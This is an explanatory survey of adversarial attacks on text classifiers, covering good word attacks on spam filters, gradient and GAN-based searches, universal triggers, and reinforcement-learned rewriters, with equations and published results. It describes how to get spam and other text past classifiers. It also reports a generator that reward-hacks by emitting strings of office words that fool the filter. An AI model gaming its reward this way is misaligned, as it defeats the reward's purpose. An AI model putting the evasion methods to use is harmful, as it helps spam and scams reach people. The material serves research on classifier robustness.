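# Generative adversarial networks and substitute models in attacks on text classifiers

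## What is an adversarial text, and what might an attacker know about the classifier?

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into a fixed set of classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or news stories into subjects. An adversarial text is one that the classifier gets wrong although a human reader would still put it in its original class. Spammers were already writing such texts in the early 2000s, and researchers have since looked for ways to produce them automatically. In two of the early strategies, the attacker trains a model of their own. This can be a generator, a network that produces or rewrites texts, trained in the manner of a generative adversarial network (GAN), where two networks train against each other. It can also be a substitute model, which imitates the classifier and which the attacker then attacks in its place. Methods differ greatly in what the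 attacker must know beforehand about the target classifier, the one they want to mislead.

Early spam filters are simple enough to write out in full. The two that Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, attacked in 2005 give every word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a message, and mark the message as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. In one of them, a naive Bayes filter, the weights come from counting, and the total is

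$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each further term compares how often word $x_i$ appears in spam and in legitimate mail. A word four times as frequent in legitimate mail contributes log(1/4), about −1.4, which makes the filter more likely to let the message through. The second filter, a maximum entropy model (equivalent here to logistic regression), has the same form but fits its weights directly to the labels. Because both filters add their terms, a spammer can leave the sales pitch unchanged and append words with negative weights until the total drops below the threshold. Lowd and Meek call this a good word attack.

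### The two conditions

The definition has two parts: an attacker designs the input to make a model err, and human readers still give it the same label. General definitions of an adversarial example often contain only the first part, as does the one in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019). The second part matters a lot for text because changing one word can change the correct label. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "this was a good movie". Changing "good" to "bad" will change a sentiment classifier's label, but it will also change any reader's, so the classifier has made no mistake.

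Their own attack, on a neural classifier of news stories, mostly changed single characters. In a sentence about the centenary of Soweto, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. To check the second condition, they had crowd workers label 600 news items, half of them altered. Median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

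The definition allows edits that a reader would notice. A spam message with forty unrelated words at the bottom looks odd, but it is still plainly spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) expresses the limit on editing as a cost. Every edit makes the message a little less effective, and a spammer will not edit so much that the email no longer helps to sell the product.

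These attacks also do not change the classifier itself. Researchers call them evasion attacks, as opposed to poisoning attacks, in which the attacker adds bad examples to the training data.

### Why methods for images do not carry over

Much of the theory of adversarial examples comes from work on images. A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, and an attacker can change each number by a tiny amount. Xu and colleagues formulate the attacker's task as finding an image $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$ that the classifier labels differently from the original $x$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a human viewer sees the same picture, so the second condition is met more or less automatically.

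Finding $x'$ is easy for an attacker who can compute gradients. The gradient of the classifier's loss (a number that measures how wrong its output is) gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change makes the error worse. The fast gradient sign method, a 2014 attack on image classifiers, takes one step of size $\varepsilon$ in that direction for all pixels at once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta,x,y))$$

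Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $y$ for the correct label.

Words cannot be changed gradually. A word is an entry in a vocabulary, often represented as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 at the word's position. There is no word nine-tenths of the way from "good" to "great". An attacker can add noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside a network, but as Ebrahimi and colleagues point out, the result is not a text anyone could send.

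A gradient is still of some use. Ebrahimi and colleagues took the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors and used it to estimate, for every possible swap of character $a$ for character $b$, how much the loss would rise. The estimate is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

with $J$ the loss. This extends a straight line across a full jump from one character to another, so it can be wrong, and the attack has to search through promising combinations of swaps. With a budget of 10% of the characters, the search misled the news classifier on more than 90% of the stories tried, even when only errors made with 0.9 confidence counted.

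The same method did badly on words. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it against a neural classifier of film-review sentences. They allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they left common function words untouched. One or two swaps produced 41 adversarial texts, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had got right. Characters and words are both discrete, so discreteness alone cannot explain the gap, and the two classifiers also differed. The likelier reason is the second condition, because replacing a word usually changes the meaning, whereas readers see through a typo.

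Discrete features also make it harder to learn a classifier's weights from outside. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied an attacker who sends inputs to a linear classifier and sees only the labels. If the features are continuous, a manageable number of queries is enough to work out every weight to within a chosen margin. If the features are either present or absent, as words in an email are, even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But if every change counts equally, the attacker can still use a manageable number of queries to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

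### The GAN game

A GAN consists of a generator $G$, which turns random numbers $z$ into samples, and a discriminator $D$, which gives each sample a probability of being real. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, likens the first to a counterfeiter and the second to the police. In the simplest version the two networks share one quantity, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

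$$\min_G \max_D\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, over real data in the first term and over random inputs in the second. The first term is highest when the discriminator scores real samples near 1, and the second is highest when it scores generated samples near 0. The generator affects only the second term. At each training step, the programmer draws a batch of real samples and a batch of random inputs, computes the gradients, and adjusts both networks slightly.

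For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{model}}(x))$, where $p_{\text{model}}$ is the distribution of generated samples. If the generator matches the data exactly, this is ½ everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than guess. Real training often doesn't reach this point. When the discriminator confidently rejects generated samples, the gradient that reaches the generator vanishes. To avoid this, the generator in a common variant described by Goodfellow maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

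The word "adversarial" has different meanings in "generative adversarial network" and "adversarial example". In the first, it refers to the game between the two networks, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, a 2026 textbook treatment, even uses "adversarial network" for the discriminator alone. In the second, the adversary is a person who wants somebody else's classifier to fail. An ordinary GAN trained on email would produce typical email, with no particular tendency to get past a spam filter, because its discriminator separates real from generated text, not spam from legitimate email. To use a GAN in an attack, the attacker has to include the target classifier, or a substitute for it, in the procedure.

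Text causes a second difficulty. The generator learns from a gradient that runs from the discriminator's score back through the sample to the generator's parameters. To produce each word of a sentence, the generator computes a probability for every word in the vocabulary and then picks one. A small change to a parameter usually leaves the chosen word the same, so the gradient is zero. At the point where the choice changes, the output jumps and the gradient does not exist. Goodfellow therefore says that a GAN with standard training cannot have discrete variables at the generator's output. A GAN for text needs a way around this limitation.

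An attacker who cannot see inside the target classifier can train a substitute model to imitate it, then use the substitute's gradients to make adversarial texts. The attacker hopes that these texts will transfer, meaning that they will also mislead the target.

### What the attacker may know

Four levels of access cover most of the published attacks.

| Access | What the attacker can get | In the case of a spam filter |
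|---|---|---|
| Full access (white-box) | The target's parameters and gradients | Every word's weight, and the threshold |
| Score access | The probability of each class, for any text sent | "Spam, 0.83" |
| Label-only access (hard-label) | The chosen class, for any text sent | Whether a test message reaches the inbox |
| No-query setting | Nothing from the target before the attack | Guesses about which words look legitimate |

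The common term "black-box" blurs these distinctions. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) applies it to an attacker who sees the model's output, "label or confidence score", though a score carries far more information than a label. Xu and colleagues add a "grey-box" setting, in which the attacker needs full access to the target to train a generator but no access to use it afterwards.

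Besides having some form of access, an attacker may know the task, the set of labels, the architecture (what kind of model the target is), the training data, and the number of queries that the operator permits or the attacker has the resources to make. A spammer already knows the task and the two labels. Knowing the training data can be as useful as knowing the parameters. Lowd and Meek observe that anyone with the exact training messages and settings of a naive Bayes filter could recompute its weights exactly, without sending it any email. More often, the attacker has only auxiliary texts, which resemble the training data.

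The number of queries an attacker can reasonably send depends on how much the attack would gain. In Lowd and Meek's example, sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable if the resulting word list gets ten million messages through the filter, but 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only a thousand accounts.

### From spam filters to neural networks

Research on spam began with the most generous of these assumptions, that the attacker knows the filter completely. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a naive Bayes classifier and an adversary, each with costs and gains. Their adversary knows everything about the filter, including the probability of each word. It finds the lowest-cost edits that bring a message below the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that such knowledge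 was unlikely in practice.

Lowd and Meek took up this point a year later in *Adversarial Learning*. In their experiments, the attacker starts with one spam message and one legitimate message and learns only from the filter's labels. More than half the time, the attack found a disguise within 17% of the lowest possible cost. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. These figures exclude the runs that failed at the first step, which made up 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy.

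Lowd and Meek's good word experiments compared an attacker who could send test messages to the filter with one who could not. They trained two spam filters on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages and counted the words an attacker must add to get half of the blocked spam through. The attacker who could not send test messages picked words that were frequent in public English texts and rare in a public archive of spam. The other attacker took a message that the filter only just blocked, added dictionary words one at a time, and kept those that got it through. A version of this attack that used more test messages also ranked the words by how much they helped.

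| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Label-only, first words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Label-only, strongest words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

With about four thousand queries, an attacker could reduce the number of words needed to get spam past the maximum entropy filter from 149 to 20. Reducing it from 20 to 9 took sixteen times as many queries. In normal use, this filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter, but an attacker who could send queries needed fewer words to get past it because it had more words with very large weights.

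The no-query row shows the attacker's best case, since it reports only the most effective public word source for each filter. The list drawn from Reuters news stories needed 112 words against naive Bayes but 735 against maximum entropy, and an attacker who cannot test anything has no way of telling which list to use. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam.

In the following decade, attacks shifted toward neural networks. Yuan and colleagues credit Battista Biggio and colleagues with the first attacks that used gradients, against linear classifiers, support vector machines and a neural network. Work on deep image classifiers followed from 2013, and by 2018 HotFlip had used gradients to attack neural text classifiers. In a neural network, the effect of a word depends on the words around it, so the words' contributions no longer simply add up. A list of good words that works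 in one message may do nothing in the next, so the attacker has to find the right changes for each text or train something that can.

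## How can a GAN help an attacker find natural-sounding texts that a classifier gets wrong?

A GAN trained on ordinary sentences can help an attacker even though it contains no information about any particular classifier. Its generator turns points in a space into sentences, so the attacker can move a point instead of editing words, which is easier. If training has gone well, most of the sentences read naturally, and points close together give similar ones. The attacker can find the point for an existing sentence, try the points around it, and send the resulting sentences to the target classifier until the label changes. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) developed this method for both images and text in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*.

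### From a sentence to a point and back

A GAN's generator cannot output words if it is trained in the standard way. Zhao, Dua and Singh avoided this problem by using an adversarially regularised autoencoder, which Zhao, Kim and colleagues (a different Zhao) had introduced the same year in *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (2017).

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a sentence $x$ into a list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into a sentence. The two networks train together, and their loss is high when the decoder gives the original sentence a low probability. This training alone ensures only that the codes of real sentences decode well, so a point between two such codes may decode to nonsense.

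The GAN deals with the points in between. Its generator $G$ turns a random vector $z$ into a code, and its discriminator $C$ compares these codes with the codes of real sentences. Codes are continuous, so the gradient can run from the discriminator back to the generator without passing through a choice of words. The game is

$$\min_G \max_C\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[C(\mathrm{enc}(x))]-\mathbb{E}_{z}[C(G(z))]$$

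This is the Wasserstein form of a GAN. The discriminator $C$, often called a critic, gives each code a score instead of a probability. If the steepness of $C$ is kept within a limit, the largest possible gap between the two average scores equals the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. Work here means the amount moved times the distance. Zhao, Kim and colleagues enforced the limit approximately by keeping every weight of the discriminator within a narrow range, and found this form more stable than other GANs.

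Each round of training first updates the encoder and decoder to reproduce sentences better, then the discriminator to tell real codes from generated ones, and finally both the generator and the encoder to make the discriminator's task harder. Updating the encoder in this last step moves the codes of real sentences towards a distribution that the generator can match. Zhao, Kim and colleagues also tried leaving out the generator and pushing the codes directly towards a fixed bell-shaped distribution, but that version suffered from mode collapse, in which a model produces the same few outputs whatever its input.

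With the generator and the decoder, an attacker can turn any random vector into a sentence. The attacker also needs to turn a given sentence into a vector, so Zhao, Dua and Singh added a third network, the inverter $I$. In their text model, a sentence is first encoded as 300 numbers, and the inverter reduces this code to a vector of 100. They trained the inverter so that the generator could turn its vectors back into nearly the original codes, and so that these vectors were distributed like the random ones used to train the generator. The attacker searches among these shorter vectors, in what is usually called the latent space.

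The inverter is only approximate, so the vector it finds for a sentence may decode to a slightly different sentence even before the search begins. Zhao, Dua and Singh found that adjusting the vector further improved the results. They also had to balance the sizes of the generator, discriminator and inverter carefully to keep training from collapsing.

### The search for the nearest point

Let $f$ be the target classifier and $z'=I(\mathrm{enc}(x))$ the point for the original sentence. The method looks for the nearest point whose sentence gets a different label:

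$$z^*=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\|\tilde z-z'\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\mathrm{dec}(G(\tilde z)))\neq f(x)$$

The result is the sentence decoded from $z^*$. The condition compares two outputs of the classifier and does not use the correct label.

The simpler of the two search procedures works outwards from $z'$. It draws a fixed number of random points at distances between 0 and 0.01, decodes each one into a sentence, and queries the target with it. If no label changes, it draws the same number of points between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on until a label changes. It then returns the successful point closest to $z'$.

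The faster procedure starts with a wide range of distances and narrows it. It samples points throughout the range. If any of them change the label, the distance of the nearest one becomes the new upper limit, and the search restarts below it. If none do, the procedure discards the inner half of the range and samples the outer half more densely. Once the range is narrower than one step, it checks thin shells just inside the best distance found, moving inwards, and stops after a set number of failures in a row. Zhao, Dua and Singh found it about four times faster, with similar results. Both procedures sample at random, so they can miss a nearer point that changes the label, and the distance they return is an upper limit on the true minimum.

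Both procedures need only label-only access, meaning they use the target's labels but not its gradients or scores, so they also work on models that have no gradients. Zhao, Dua and Singh also attacked a random forest, a classifier made of decision trees, on images of handwritten digits. The attacker can also define the label as the result of a yes-or-no test. In October 2017, they searched for English sentences for which Google Translate's German translation left out a verb. They found "People sitting in a living room eating", whose translation omitted "eating".

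The attacker also needs texts to train the GAN. These need no labels, but they should come from the same distribution as the texts to be attacked. This was easy to arrange in the experiment, because the training sentences and the sentences under attack both came from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a collection of 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. The GAN trained only on sentences of up to ten words. A spammer would have to collect emails similar to the spam, and emails are much longer than that.

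The number of queries can be calculated from the settings Zhao, Dua and Singh used for text, which were steps of 0.01 and 100 samples per step. The slower search needs about 26 steps, or 2,600 queries, to reach a distance of 0.26. They did not publish this figure, and their reported distances came from the faster search, which would probably need fewer queries. An attacker can also save queries by not sending the same sentence twice, since many neighbouring points decode to identical words. Still, each sentence needs its own search. Lowd and Meek's good word attack also took thousands of queries, but the spammer could reuse the resulting list on other messages.

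### Results on three entailment classifiers

The text experiments used textual entailment, a task in which a classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). The attack changed only the hypothesis. Zhao, Dua and Singh trained three classifiers of increasing complexity. The first averages word embeddings, the second uses an LSTM, a network that processes each sentence word by word, and the third uses a TreeLSTM, which processes each sentence according to its grammatical structure.

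| Classifier | Test accuracy | Mean distance to a changed label | Queries in the slower search (calculated) | Judged grammatical | Judged similar to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged embeddings | 62.04% | 0.12 | about 1,200 | not tested | not tested |
| LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | about 1,400 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | about 2,600 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The distances are averages over 1,260 test sentences. When the three classifiers were given the same sentence, the TreeLSTM needed the largest move 66% of the time. Zhao, Dua and Singh concluded that the distance could be used to compare classifiers when no labelled data are available. Their evidence for text comes from three classifiers, but they had broader evidence from images, where distance and accuracy rose together across 80 digit classifiers.

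The last two columns come from a small pilot study with human readers, which used 20 sentence pairs and collected four responses to each question. The readers judged most of the altered hypotheses grammatical, so the GAN produced fairly natural sentences. Similarity was much lower for the TreeLSTM. The readers did not say which label they would give the altered pair, so the study can't establish how many of the sentences were adversarial texts.

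### Does a small move keep the correct label?

The method assumes, as Zhao, Dua and Singh state, that the new sentence still belongs to the original class if the move in the latent space is small enough. They add that attacks on images depend on the same assumption and also fail when the change is large. This comparison slightly understates the difficulty with text, where a reader can notice even the smallest change.

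The examples printed in the paper give a rough check on whether the classifiers' errors are real. One premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling", with the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog", and the correct label is contradiction. Against the LSTM, the search found "The person is walking a dog", which the classifier labeled as entailment. This is a real error, because a man who is grilling is still not walking a dog. The classifier with averaged embeddings also made a real error, on "The man is walking by the dog". For the TreeLSTM, the search had to drop most of the original hypothesis to find "A man is winning a race", which the classifier labeled neutral. If the two sentences describe the same man, the correct label is still contradiction, but only because almost any activity other than grilling would contradict the premise.

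The other premise is "The man walks among the large trees", with the hypothesis "The man is lost in the woods". The correct label is neutral, since he may or may not be lost. The LSTM changed its answer to contradiction for "The man is crying in the woods", which is again a real error. The TreeLSTM also changed its answer to contradiction for "The man is lost in a bed", but that answer is right, because a man in a bed is not walking among trees. The classifier with averaged embeddings is listed as changing from contradiction to neutral for "The man is lost at the woods". If the listing is correct, that classifier was wrong about the original sentence and right about the altered one.

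On this reading, three of the six sentences are clear adversarial texts, one is doubtful and two are not adversarial at all. Six illustrations cannot give a success rate, and Zhao, Dua and Singh report none that takes the correct label into account. Still, both sentences found against the strongest classifier are among the weak cases, and there is a general reason to expect this. A classifier that never made a mistake would change its label only when the correct label changed. The search would move outwards until it reached a sentence with a different correct label, and would return that sentence as a success. The better the classifier, the more of these false successes the search will return. The distance can therefore be a reasonable measure of a classifier's accuracy even though it is a poor guide to how often the attack works.

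The autoencoder arranges sentences in the latent space without using the task's labels, so sentences that are close together may need different labels. Near "A man playing an electric guitar on stage", the model produced one sentence about an acoustic guitar, one about an accordion and one about a man playing with an elephant. A classifier that detects mentions of people should give them all the same label, but a classifier of musical subjects should not. If a spammer rewrote an advertisement this way, the new text might also advertise something else.

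A later framework, *NaturalAdversaries*, also uses a generative model to find natural-looking texts that a classifier gets wrong, but it first estimates which words in an input matter most to the classifier's decision. The generative model then writes a text based on those words. There are versions for attackers with and without access to the classifier's parameters.

### Phrases that work on many texts

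An attacker doesn't have to repeat the work for each sentence if one phrase works on nearly every text. In 2019, Eric Wallace and colleagues showed that such phrases, now called universal triggers, exist for neural classifiers. A trigger of a few words, placed in front of almost any input, moves the classifier towards a chosen label. Triggers resemble the good words that worked against spam filters. Wallace and colleagues used the target's gradients to find triggers one word at a time, and the results were strings of unrelated words, which are easy to detect. The words in one of their triggers appeared on average 14 times in a collection of film reviews, compared with 6,700 times for the words of ordinary reviews.

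Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, used the adversarially regularised autoencoder, already trained on a large general collection of text, to find triggers that read more like English. The search still needs labelled texts like the ones under attack, which Song and colleagues took from a separate part of the same dataset. The generator and decoder turn a random vector into a phrase, which the attack places in front of a batch of these texts with the same correct label. The attack then computes how the target's loss on the batch changes with the vector, and moves the vector in the direction that raises the loss. It uses a smooth approximation of the decoder's choice of words so that a gradient can pass through that step. The vector has to stay within a fixed distance of its starting point, because phrases decoded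 from too far away stop being fluent. The attack repeats this process from 256 starting points and picks the phrase that best balances lowering accuracy with sounding natural, where naturalness is measured with the language model GPT-2.

This attack needs no inverter because it doesn't have to generate text close to a given sentence. The original text stays in place after the trigger, which protects the correct label better than a short distance in the latent space does. However, the attack requires full access to the target classifier, whereas Zhao, Dua and Singh needed only its output labels.

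Song and colleagues tested eight-word triggers on an LSTM that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative. They excluded words that express sentiment so that the trigger would not change the correct answer. They also ran two controls without gradients, which tried 256 random candidates and kept the most effective.

| Phrase placed in front of the review | Accuracy on positive reviews | Accuracy on negative reviews |
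|---|---|---|
| None | 89.00% | 82.57% |
| Best of 256 random phrases from the GAN | 43.23% | 39.69% |
| GAN phrase found with gradients | 26.95% | 8.55% |
| Best of 256 random word strings | 41.58% | 20.07% |
| Word string found with gradients (Wallace and colleagues' method) | 15.51% | 2.85% |

Even without gradients, an attacker with label-only access could try random GAN phrases on a set of reviews and bring accuracy down to about 40%, although testing every phrase on many reviews takes a lot of queries. The gradients matter most for negative reviews, where they reduce accuracy from about 40% to under 9%. The word strings lower accuracy more than the GAN phrases in every comparison in the table, so making the phrases sound natural weakens the attack.

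For the same attack on an entailment classifier, contradictory pairs are a fairer test than entailed pairs. The trigger goes in front of the hypothesis, and a hypothesis that contradicts the premise still does so after the addition. Accuracy on contradictory pairs fell from 79.83% to 26.78%, compared with 42.79% for the best random GAN phrase. Accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 89.76% to zero, but the classifier may be right to change its label on these pairs, because a hypothesis that now also contains an unrelated claim no longer follows from the premise. Even the random GAN phrases lowered accuracy on entailed pairs to 0.03%.

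Crowd workers judged 44.27% of the GAN-based attack texts to be natural, about twice the share for Wallace and colleagues' method (22.84%) but well below that for real text (83.11%). As in the earlier pilot study, the workers judged only naturalness and did not label the texts. NUAT-GAN, a method from 2024, also uses a GAN to produce natural-looking triggers.

Researchers can now get fluent triggers without a GAN. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) reused Wallace and colleagues' gradient search over words. They kept only candidates that fit common grammatical patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and penalised phrases that GPT-2 found improbable. With three-word triggers and full access to a sentiment classifier, they reduced its accuracy from 91% to as little as 4% on positive reviews, and from 89% to 12% on negative ones. These figures are lower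 than most of Song and colleagues', but the comparison is misleading because the triggers express strong sentiment. A human reader may no longer consider a favourable review favourable if it opens with an insult. In one of the paper's baselines, repeating one common negative adjective three times cut accuracy on positive reviews to 38%.

The same difficulty appears in fact-checking, where a classifier decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that the triggers that lowered accuracy most also reversed the claim's meaning, and suggests that this is partly why they worked. When the search also had to keep the claim's meaning close to the original, it found triggers that preserved the label better but misled the classifier less.

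## Can a generator be trained against the classifier itself?

An attacker can also use the target classifier while training the GAN, rather than only afterward as in the previous section. If this works, the trained generator can rewrite any spam message to get past the classifier without a new search each time. Wong (2017), in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, tried this by replacing the discriminator with the target classifier.

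### The classifier in the discriminator's place

In Wong's design, the generator rewrites a spam message $x$ as $x'$, and training raises the target's score for how likely $x'$ is to be legitimate mail. The target never changes, because the attacker cannot retrain somebody else's filter, so training is no longer a game between two networks. Unlike an ordinary discriminator, the target does not measure whether a text looks real, so $x'$ can score high without reading like English.

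No gradient reaches the generator, because choosing words interrupts it and an attacker with score access cannot see inside the target classifier. Wong therefore used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. Jiwei Li and colleagues had used it in 2017 to train a dialogue generator against a discriminator.

REINFORCE needs only the generator's own probabilities. For each message $x$, the generator gives every possible rewrite $x'$ a probability $p_\theta(x'\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. If $r(x')$ is the reward for a rewrite, the average reward is

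$$J(\theta)=\sum_{x'}p_\theta(x'\mid x)\,r(x')$$

The reward for a given rewrite does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities need differentiating. Because $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, the gradient equals an average over the generator's own outputs:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\theta}\big[\,r(x')\,\nabla\log p_\theta(x'\mid x)\,\big]$$

An attacker can estimate this average by sampling. The generator produces a rewrite, the attacker sends it to the target and works out the reward, and the parameters move in the direction

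$$\big(r(x')-b\big)\sum_t\nabla\log p_\theta(x'_t\mid x,x'_1,\dots,x'_{t-1})$$

Here $x'_t$ is the $t$-th word of the rewrite and $b$ is a baseline, which in Wong's version is a running average of earlier rewards. If recent rewards averaged 0.2, a rewrite with reward 0.5 becomes more likely and one with reward 0.1 becomes less likely. The baseline makes the estimates less noisy, but they remain noisy because each rewrite gets a single reward. A thirty-word text may contain one helpful substitution and several harmful ones, and the update makes them all more likely or all less likely.

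A reward for misleading the target would not be enough, since the generator could earn it by writing a legitimate email about something else. Wong's reward therefore has two parts:

$$r(x')=\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,Q_-(x')+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\cos\big(\text{Judge}(x),\text{Judge}(x')\big)$$

$Q_-(x')$ is the probability that the target assigns to the wrong class, here "not spam". The judge is a separate autoencoder, trained to reproduce emails from the same collection. It encodes the original and the rewrite as vectors, whose cosine is 1 when they point the same way. Wong reasoned that a classifier learns a narrow view of the text because it only has to separate two classes, and that a network trained to reproduce whole emails should measure similarity more impartially. Wong did not test the judge against human readers. The two weights add up to 1, and the experiments set $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$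 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95.

### The test on Enron emails

Wong tested the method on the Enron spam collection, which contains about 34,000 labelled emails. To reduce the computation needed for training, Wong cut every email to 30 words or punctuation marks, limited the vocabulary to 4,628 entries, and replaced all other words with an "unknown" marker. The target was a naive Bayes filter, which still classified 96.0% of held-out emails correctly after these cuts. The generator started as a copy of the judge, so at first it roughly reproduced its input. It then trained on 1,717 spam messages that neither the filter nor the judge had been trained on.

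The paper prints excerpts instead of a success rate because training broke down too early for a proper evaluation. The first three rows below come from the full set of messages. The last two come from a second experiment with the 171 messages (10%) that the filter was least sure were spam.

| Original | Rewrite | "Not spam" before | "Not spam" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "look younger + more energy + lose weight in three" | "my age l i ve a long times weight weeks in in best" | $3.8\times10^{-14}$ | $3.8\times10^{-10}$ |
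| "why pay more? get free life insurance quotes" | "why pay us? get your online insurance quotes" | $3.7\times10^{-17}$ | $4.8\times10^{-16}$ |
| "you have won a prize" | "you have won a", with the prize deleted | $3.3\times10^{-9}$ | $1.9\times10^{-7}$ |
| "just found a site called" | "have found a site called" | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| A citizen who is "son of the late former president" | "kind of of president - president president ceo" | 0.008 | 0.984 |

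Only one of the displayed rewrites from the full set passed the 0.5 threshold, and the filter had already rated the original message, about "smart spam control", as legitimate at 0.99. Some of the substitutions do make sense. The generator replaced words typical of spam with related but less typical words, or deleted them.

A naive Bayes filter adds up the weights of a message's words. On that scale, the weight-loss message began about 30.9 units below the threshold, and the rewrite raised it by 9.2, or 30% of the way. But the reward uses the probability, which rose by less than a billionth. A slight change in the judge's similarity score would outweigh that, so for most of these messages the filter's score gave the generator almost nothing to learn from.

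The easier subset was meant to reduce this problem, and it produced the only displayed rewrite that crossed the threshold and got past the filter. The original opens with a president's son introducing himself, a familiar start to a money scam. The rewrite omits this story, and a reader could hardly tell what the sender wants. It would be useless to the scammer, and it is doubtful whether it counts as an adversarial text.

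### How the training failed

At high values of $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$, the rewrites drifted from the meaning of the originals. A message announcing a lottery win became "our teens health health promotions", which still looks like spam but advertises something else.

As training went on, the generator also produced strings of words typical of Enron's business mail, such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda". These scored very well with the filter. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It resembles Lowd and Meek's good word attack, except that their spammer kept the sales pitch.

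Wong's formula makes this outcome likely. If $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ is 0.9, an exact copy of a message that the filter classifies as spam with certainty gets a reward of about 0.1, all of it for similarity. A string of office words unrelated to the message can get 0.9. The two rewards are equal when $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ is 0.5, and at any higher value the nonsense gets the higher reward. A good adversarial text would get more than either, but the generator has to find one first.

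Every run ended in mode collapse within one to four epochs (passes through the training messages). The generator then repeated the same few meaningless words, and changing the learning rate and other settings did not prevent the collapse. Li and colleagues had seen similar instability in their dialogue generator. Wong's explanation, taken from their work, is that a generator that starts producing poor outputs gets one low reward after another. Each low reward makes the generator less likely to repeat its last attempt but doesn't show it what to write instead.

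Wong suggested penalising repeated words, giving a reward after each word instead of only at the end, and bringing back a real discriminator to distinguish human text from generated text. The results on the easier messages also suggested training on those first and then moving on to harder ones.

### Starting from a model that can already paraphrase

A generator that can already paraphrase has less to learn by trial and error. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, first trained theirs on 5 million paraphrase pairs from sources such as web text, Quora questions and tweets. They added random misspellings to these pairs and also included pairs that differed only in spelling. The generator works with both words and characters, so it can replace a word or misspell it. This first stage did not train it to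 make changes that would mislead a particular classifier.

They also built a small substitute model into the generator. It is an attention layer, which gives each input word a weight and combines the words into one summary vector. They trained this layer so that the summary would predict the target's output. The words with the largest weights are then the ones that seem to affect that output most, and the generator uses the summary to decide where to make changes. This substitute only indicates which words to edit, whereas in the transfer attacks mentioned earlier, the attacker attacks the substitute in place of the target. The rewards still come from the target.

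For the reinforcement learning, they replaced Wong's running average with a self-critical baseline. For each text, the model produces two rewrites. One, $y'$, is a random sample, and the other, $\hat y$, always takes the most probable next word. Training minimises

$$-\big(r(y')-r(\hat y)\big)\sum_j\log p(y'_j\mid x,y'_1,\dots,y'_{j-1})$$

The formula printed in the paper also has $\hat y$ in the last factor, but this seems to be a slip, since the paper's description of the method calls for the sampled text. A sample becomes more likely only if it gets a higher reward than the model's default rewrite of the same message. Comparing rewrites of the same message matters when some messages are much harder than others. With a single average for all messages, even the best rewrite of a hard message may fall below the average, and training will then discourage it.

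The reward has three parts:

$$r(y)=(1-P_l)+0.5\,R_S+0.25\,R_L$$

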